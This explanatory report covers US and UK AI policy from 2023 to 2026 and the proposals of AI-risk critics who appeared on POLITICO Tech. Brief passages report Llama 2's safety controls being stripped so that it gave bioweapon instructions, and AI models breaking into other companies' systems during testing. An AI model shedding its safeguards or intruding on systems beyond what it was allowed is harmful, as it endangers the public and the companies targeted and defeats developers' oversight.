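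Both governments had changed by the next British interview. Keir Starmer, the new prime minister, visited Donald Trump in February 2025 and announced talks on an economic deal "with advanced technology at its core". In POLITICO's *The U.S. and UK will broker a tech deal* (2025), Overly and Joseph Bambridge, a POLITICO editor in London, discussed the likely sticking points.

Peter Kyle, Donelan's Labour successor, came on the show on 24 March. POLITICO's note for the episode, *‘Nothing is off the table’* (2025), described him as a "relentless believer" in cooperation but listed some reasons for doubt: the Trump administration disliked Britain's digital taxes and its record on free speech, and Elon Musk openly disdained Starmer. The note is more sceptical of its guest than those for Donelan's first interview and Mian's.

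Kyle's optimism was partly justified. During Trump's state visit that September, the two governments signed a technology agreement. Pinsent Masons' *US-UK deal envisages policy to support AI adoption* describes their plan for "pro-innovation AI policy frameworks" and wider use of American and British AI. The two countries were still working together on AI, but their focus had moved from testing it to selling and using it.

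### The order, the institutes and the summits by late 2026

Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. In another order that month, he told officials to review everything agencies had done under Biden's (Federal Register, 2025).

According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Trump's order of June 2026 includes tasks similar to those in Biden's but concentrates on cybersecurity. Companies can volunteer to let the government examine a new model for 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. For participants, this goes further than Biden's reporting rule, which required companies to give the government their own test results, but companies that refuse have no such duty.

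The administration finalised the tests in August, days after Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that their AI had broken into other companies' systems (Rozen, 2026, *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*). The framework was still secret in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026), so outsiders couldn't judge how demanding it was.

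The American institute still exists, but it has lost much of its independence. It is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, a recent name that FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) explained in late October. In June, a House committee advanced a bill to put the centre into law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Its director resigned in July after three months in the job, according to Bennet's *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (2026). ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) found that by November the centre's staff were reporting to the White House, it had no permanent leader, and it had stopped publishing its research.

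Britain's AI institute, renamed the AI Security Institute in February 2025, still tests new models and publishes results. This is roughly the opposite of what the rivalry to lead on AI might have suggested in 2023, when the United States had the companies and the legal powers and Britain had a new institute and a summit.

The summits continued in Seoul in May 2024, Paris in February 2025 and New Delhi in February 2026, but "safety" dropped out of the title. The Paris meeting was called the AI Action Summit and the New Delhi one the AI Impact Summit. The United States and Britain declined to sign the final declaration in Paris. After Starmer resigned in June 2026, Chatham House's *What the UK government should do on AI and tech policy* (2026) advised his successor to build the national strengths and alliances that give a "middle power" leverage, a humbler position than the one Donelan and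 Mian had promoted in Washington.

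## What did the guests who warned about AI ask Washington to do?

Overly interviewed senators and ministers who were making AI policy, as well as critics who thought that policy was too slow or too weak. The critics' talks, papers and testimony from the same period fill in much of what the short episode notes leave out.

### Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin

Harris and Raskin founded the Center for Humane Technology and had campaigned for years against the business models of social media companies. POLITICO Tech released their interview, *How to confront the 'AI dilemma'*, on 18 September 2023, five days after they spoke at the first AI Insight Forum. Politico summarised their message in the episode note as a warning that Washington would have to speed up to keep the risks of AI in check.

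The title echoes The A.I. Dilemma, a talk Harris and Raskin had given that March. They argued that a technology that gives its owners power starts a race, which ends badly unless the competitors coordinate. A company that holds back a model for more tests loses customers to one that doesn't, even if both would rather be careful. Harris and Raskin therefore wanted to slow the public release of new models, but not research on them, and to make developers prove a model safe before releasing it.

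If they were right about the race, voluntary promises won't work, and only a rule that binds every competitor will. But an American law doesn't bind Chinese companies. Harris and Raskin replied in the talk that Chinese developers were learning from American releases, so fewer releases would slow them down too. That reply was stronger in 2023 than it is now, because the best openly available models are now Chinese.

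On the day of the interview, their organisation, the Center for Humane Technology, also released its own podcast about the forum, *Inside the First AI Insight Forum in Washington* (2023). In it they described criticising Meta's language model in front of Mark Zuckerberg. The Washington Post reported that Harris told the room his team had needed only $800 and a few hours to strip the safety controls from Llama 2, a model that Meta lets anyone download. He said the model then gave them instructions for making a biological weapon. Zuckerberg answered that people could already find such instructions online.

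Both men could be right, because the danger depends on how much a model adds to what an attacker can find with a search engine. Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024) tested this for the think tank RAND in *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*. Some of their teams planned an attack with a language model and others with only the internet, and the plans were about equally workable. The result supports Zuckerberg's view, but only for 2023 models. A company can't recall an open model if a later test shows that it helps attackers.

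Harris and Raskin sometimes claimed more than their evidence supported. On their own podcast, Harris said that GPT-3, an older OpenAI model, couldn't find security flaws in code, and the Center for Humane Technology had to publish a correction. In the March talk, they said that half of AI researchers saw at least a 10% chance of human extinction from our inability to control AI. The figure came from a 2022 survey by the research group AI Impacts. Only 17% of the researchers it contacted replied, and only 162 people answered that question, which also covered outcomes short of extinction, such as a permanent loss of human power. In a larger survey the next year, between 38% and 51% of the 2,778 respondents, depending on the question's wording, gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction. Serious worry was common among the researchers who replied, though "half" was at the high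 end.

### Malo Bourgon

Malo Bourgon runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley that studies how to make smarter-than-human AI safe. The directory Podm8 dates his POLITICO Tech interview to 12 December 2023, six days after he briefed senators at the eighth forum. The show had aired a nearly opposite view on 8 December, in an episode subtitled "Why today might be the real problem".

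According to the POLITICO Tech note, Bourgon "doesn't know exactly what existential threats AI poses" but wants to prepare for them anyway. The note also places him among people who fear what will happen if AI "falls into the wrong hands". That fear is milder than the one in the *Written statement of MIRI CEO Malo Bourgon to the AI Insight Forum* (2023), where he argued that the AI itself would be the danger, whoever owned it.

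Bourgon began the statement with chess, arguing that once researchers automate a mental task, machines usually pass the best humans and stay ahead. He expected the same to happen with scientific research, persuasion and strategies for gaining power. He then argued that humans have driven many species to extinction without hating them, because human goals conflicted with what those species needed. To avoid the same fate, people would have to give AI the right goals. But developers "grow" a model from data instead of designing its parts, so they can't read its goals from the trillions of numbers inside it. Bourgon thought that solving this problem might take generations, and that extinction was the most likely result of building smarter-than-human AI before then. He added that the AI systems of 2023 posed no existential threat.

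Bourgon could want preparation without naming a threat, just as a beginner can be sure of losing to a chess program without knowing which move will beat him. But the comparison assumes that AI will oppose us. Programmers design a chess program to win, while Bourgon's case depends on AI acquiring goals that nobody chose and that conflict with ours.

He asked Congress for several measures, some of them modest:

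- Companies would have to test models for dangerous abilities and report the results to the new AI Safety Institute, which could stop development in a national security emergency.
- A new office would license the most advanced AI development.
- The government would keep a registry of advanced AI chips, with their location, owner and use, and would spend more on catching smugglers.
- The United States would lead a coalition of countries that agreed not to build smarter-than-human AI until scientists broadly agreed it was safe. Members would keep advanced chips in a limited number of monitored data centres, with no exceptions for governments or armies, and deny them to countries outside.

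At the same forum, Hodan Omaar of the Center for Data Innovation, a technology think tank, urged lawmakers to stay clear-eyed about "grandiose, uncertain claims". Her *Statement to the US Senate AI Insight Forum* noted that new technologies have often led people to predict that humanity would destroy itself. A few months later, Ted Lieu, who had once called himself "freaked out" by advanced AI, told Politico that fear alone was not enough to write a law. "I would need to know what is the threat or the harm," he said in *In DC, a new wave of AI lobbyists gains the upper hand*.

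Lieu's objection is stronger against Bourgon's international ban than against his tests and chip registry, because Congress needs tests to get the information Lieu wanted. A ban would restrict everyone in order to prevent something that has never happened, so it would need strong evidence to justify it.

MIRI has since put the ban first. In January 2024, Bourgon announced in *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* that policy and public communication would probably come before research. Stewart (2024) explained in *April 2024 Newsletter* that MIRI had become more pessimistic about solving the technical problem in time and more hopeful that governments would agree to stop. The stated aim of its communications strategy that year was "Shut it Down". MIRI expected ordinary politics to reduce strong bills to "ineffective compromises", so it decided to state its full demand bluntly. In the meantime,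 it wanted governments to build an "off-switch", meaning enough control over computing power to halt dangerous projects later.

Bourgon's goal had changed less than his organisation's tone, since the coalition in his 2023 statement already amounted to a ban. One reader of his strategy update called the tone of the POLITICO Tech interview "very grounded and reasonable" and hoped that Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's best-known writer, would adopt it. Another predicted that MIRI would gain little political influence and would put people off technical research that might have helped.

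MIRI's president, Nate Soares, argued for an international halt in a bestselling book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and discussed it on a Carnegie Endowment podcast (Bateman and Soares, 2025). Bourgon was still arguing for a ban on superintelligence at a Yale event in April 2026 (Owens Pierre, 2026). The organisers had originally planned a debate between him and Dean Ball, a former White House AI adviser.

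### Yoshua Bengio

Yoshua Bengio, who had helped to create the technology, also gave a warning on POLITICO Tech, on 8 February 2024. He shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computing. Politico wrote in its note for the episode, *Why one ‘godfather of AI’ warns humans must exert control* (2024), that he had spent most of his career making AI smarter and now wanted to stop it from destroying humanity. The host of the podcast Obsolete compared him to the Manhattan Project physicists who later opposed the hydrogen bomb.

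Bengio changed his mind mostly because AI was progressing so quickly. He told a Senate hearing in July 2023 that he used to think human-level AI was decades or even centuries away, but that after ChatGPT he thought it could arrive within a few years or a couple of decades. In December he reminded senators in the *Written Statement of Professor Yoshua Bengio* (2023) that the most advanced model of 2019 could not reliably count to ten.

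His proposals from that period are in *Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress* (2023), which he wrote with Geoffrey Hinton and others. They wanted developers to register their most advanced models, report incidents, protect whistleblowers and let outsiders examine their work. They wanted governments to be ready to license the development of exceptionally capable models and to halt it. They also called on companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. California later required incident reports and protected whistleblowers in SB 53, but Congress has made none of these proposals binding law.

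Andrew Ng, a computer scientist and investor, told the forum nearly the opposite in his *Written Statement of Andrew Ng Before the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum* (2023), which described AI as a general-purpose technology with "vastly overhyped fears of catastrophe". If he was right, lawmakers should punish harmful uses and leave the development of models alone, as they do with most general-purpose tools. That is a good approach to many harms, such as fraud, but it doesn't cover the break-ins that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in the summer of 2026, which their models carried out during testing. Nobody had chosen a harmful use, so Bengio's rules for developers fit that case better.

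Politico repeated the interview in June 2024. Bengio appealed to Governor Newsom that September. He returned to the podcast in February 2025, just before the Paris summit, to urge leaders not to give up on safety, according to the note for POLITICO Tech's *An AI safety expert’s plea in Paris* (2025).

### Gary Marcus

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and founder of several companies, wanted strict laws for nearly the opposite reason. He first appeared on the show on 9 April 2024. The note for POLITICO Tech's *One critic's case for why artificial intelligence is actually dumb* lists him among the experts pressing Schumer for "sweeping and stringent" legislation on a technology he didn't think was very smart. POLITICO Magazine was to publish his outline of a big AI bill the next day. He returned on 16 September to discuss his book *Taming Silicon Valley*, which he also discussed at length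 with the editor of Tech Policy Press (Hendrix, 2024, in *Gary Marcus Wants to Tame Silicon Valley*).

Marcus saw no contradiction between calling AI unreliable and calling it dangerous, because he thought the danger came from people relying on it. A chatbot that invents facts can defame someone, and software that repeats old hiring patterns can reject qualified applicants. Marcus compared AI companies to factories that dump chemicals in a river and leave the public to clean up. Expecting customers to abandon a bad product doesn't solve this problem, because the person who loses a job or appears in a fake nude image is often not the customer.

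His list had about 11 items, including data privacy, liability for harm, disclosure of training data, and tests of risks and benefits before a wide release. The most important item was a permanent federal AI agency. He argued that the Senate doesn't study the trial data each time a company invents a drug, because the Food and Drug Administration has experts to do it. He also wanted public money for other kinds of AI, and he suggested that people boycott generative AI until companies paid the artists and writers whose work they used.

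Marcus doubted that Congress would create the agency soon, since it would take authority from many existing agencies. By May 2025 he was defending state laws instead. He and Maryland state senator Katie Fry Hester opposed the House's moratorium in *On AI Policy, Congress Shouldn’t Cut States Off at the Knees* (2025). James Maroney, the Connecticut state senator who had discussed his own bill on POLITICO Tech, signed the letter the article was based on.

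Marcus agreed with Harris and Raskin about competition and cited Microsoft as an example. In 2016 the company withdrew its chatbot Tay within hours after it began repeating Nazi slogans. In 2023 a newer Microsoft chatbot told a New York Times reporter to get a divorce, but the company "put a few band-aids on it and rushed forward", in Marcus's words, because it was now racing Google. Marcus didn't call human extinction impossible, but he thought companies used talk of it to distract people from harms they didn't know how to fix.

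His view of what AI can do has held up poorly. In 2024 he said that chatbots "can't actually reason", and his favourite example was a chatbot that failed to work out how to get a man and a woman across a river in a boat. He expected people to look back within five years on the huge investment in larger models and ask, "What were they thinking?" The Carnegie Endowment (2023) had made a similar argument the month Harris and Raskin came on the show, warning that brilliance at some tasks may not lead to general intelligence and noting that self-driving cars had yet to live up to expectations.

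In July 2025 a Google DeepMind model solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students. The contest's coordinators graded its proofs and gave it a gold-medal score. A system that can do that can reason, and models have improved a great deal since. The 2025 model worked entirely in ordinary language, whereas Google's silver-medal system of the year before had combined neural networks with rule-based software, as Marcus had wanted developers to do.

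Marcus's argument about reliability is stronger. A model that solves hard problems can still invent facts or repeat old biases. His policies also still make sense despite his mistake about reasoning, because more capable systems will be used for more decisions, and their errors will affect more people.

### The money behind the warnings

Overly also examined who funded some of the warnings. On 20 October 2023 he and Brendan Bordelon discussed what the POLITICO Tech note called "the motives and ethics" of Open Philanthropy, one of the biggest funders linked to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good by evidence and reasoning. A week earlier, in *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, Bordelon (2023) had reported that Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks.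 Most of its money came from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna.

The fellows came through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which Open Philanthropy had helped start with nearly $3 million. Heinrich, Rounds and Young, Schumer's three partners on AI, each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Open Philanthropy had also given RAND more than $15 million that year and a Georgetown University think tank $97 million since 2019. In April, a RAND researcher, Jeff Alstott, had sent out a plan for licensing advanced AI and asked recipients to keep it off the public internet. He said he had shared it with about 40 congressional staff.

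Critics told Politico that this network was pulling Congress towards speculative dangers and away from bias, privacy and copyright. One of them, Suresh Venkatasubramanian, had been Overly's guest two days before the Bordelon episode. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, added that only a few companies could cope with a licensing system, so it would protect OpenAI and Anthropic from competitors. Open Philanthropy had ties to both companies. It had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017, one of its staff sat on Anthropic's board, and Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic.

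Open Philanthropy spokesman Mike Levine denied that the organization or its funders were after money. He said the OpenAI grant was for safety work and bought no shares, and Moskovitz promised to give any profit from Anthropic to philanthropy. Levine also argued that rules for the most powerful models would burden the largest companies and spare small ones. That is true for companies that stay small, but Raji was worried about those that want to catch up with the largest. Anthropic's position doesn't fully fit her theory, since Jack Clark had said in June that he opposed licensing because it "looks like picking winners".

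Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, said the programme pursued no policy goals and didn't select fellows for their views on long-term risk. But Open Philanthropy said in a 2022 document that it would consider applicants who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks, though it also valued "ideological diversity". RAND said its rules stop funders from influencing its findings. The biological weapons study partly supports this, because its result was less alarming than the funder's concerns might suggest.

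The case for more disclosure is strong, even though the evidence for a financial motive is weak. David Skaggs, a former congressman who once chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, wanted full disclosure of where the fellows came from. Lawmakers can reasonably expect that even from a funder with good intentions. *Fortune* went too far when it said Horizon was "covertly wielding influence" (Lazzaro, 2023, in *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington*), because Horizon named fellows and their placements on its website, which Bordelon used as a source.

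In a discussion on the effective altruists' forum, *Politico article on Open Phil, Horizon Fellowship, and EA*, one commenter cited a claim that many of the movement's institutions avoided funding public campaigns for a pause in AI because doing so might reduce their influence. If so, they favoured funding people who worked quietly inside government over those who, like MIRI, demanded a shutdown.

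The network had some influence. RAND's chief executive told staff in October 2023 that its analyses had informed new export controls and an executive action due the following week, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*. But the network did not get a licensing law, and by 2024 it had richer opponents. IBM and Meta were leading a campaign against strict rules for advanced AI, joined by Nvidia, Andreessen Horowitz and the billionaire Charles Koch, according to *In DC, a new wave of AI lobbyists gains the upper hand*.

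### Where the guests agreed

Harris, Raskin, Marcus and Bengio had all signed the March 2023 open letter that asked AI companies to pause their largest projects for six months. They and Bourgon disagreed about which danger was most urgent, but all five wanted companies to check a model's safety before releasing it.

| Guest | Main danger | Check before release | Other main request |
|---|---|---|---|
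| Harris and Raskin | Competition leads companies to release unsafe models | Developers prove the model is safe | Slower public releases |
| Bourgon | Humans lose control of smarter AI | Developers report tests, and government can stop them | An international ban and control of chips |
| Bengio | Powerful AI escapes control or helps people do great harm | Outsiders examine the most advanced models | Licences and far more safety research |
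| Marcus | Unreliable AI causes discrimination, fraud and disinformation | Developers test risks and benefits | A federal AI agency |
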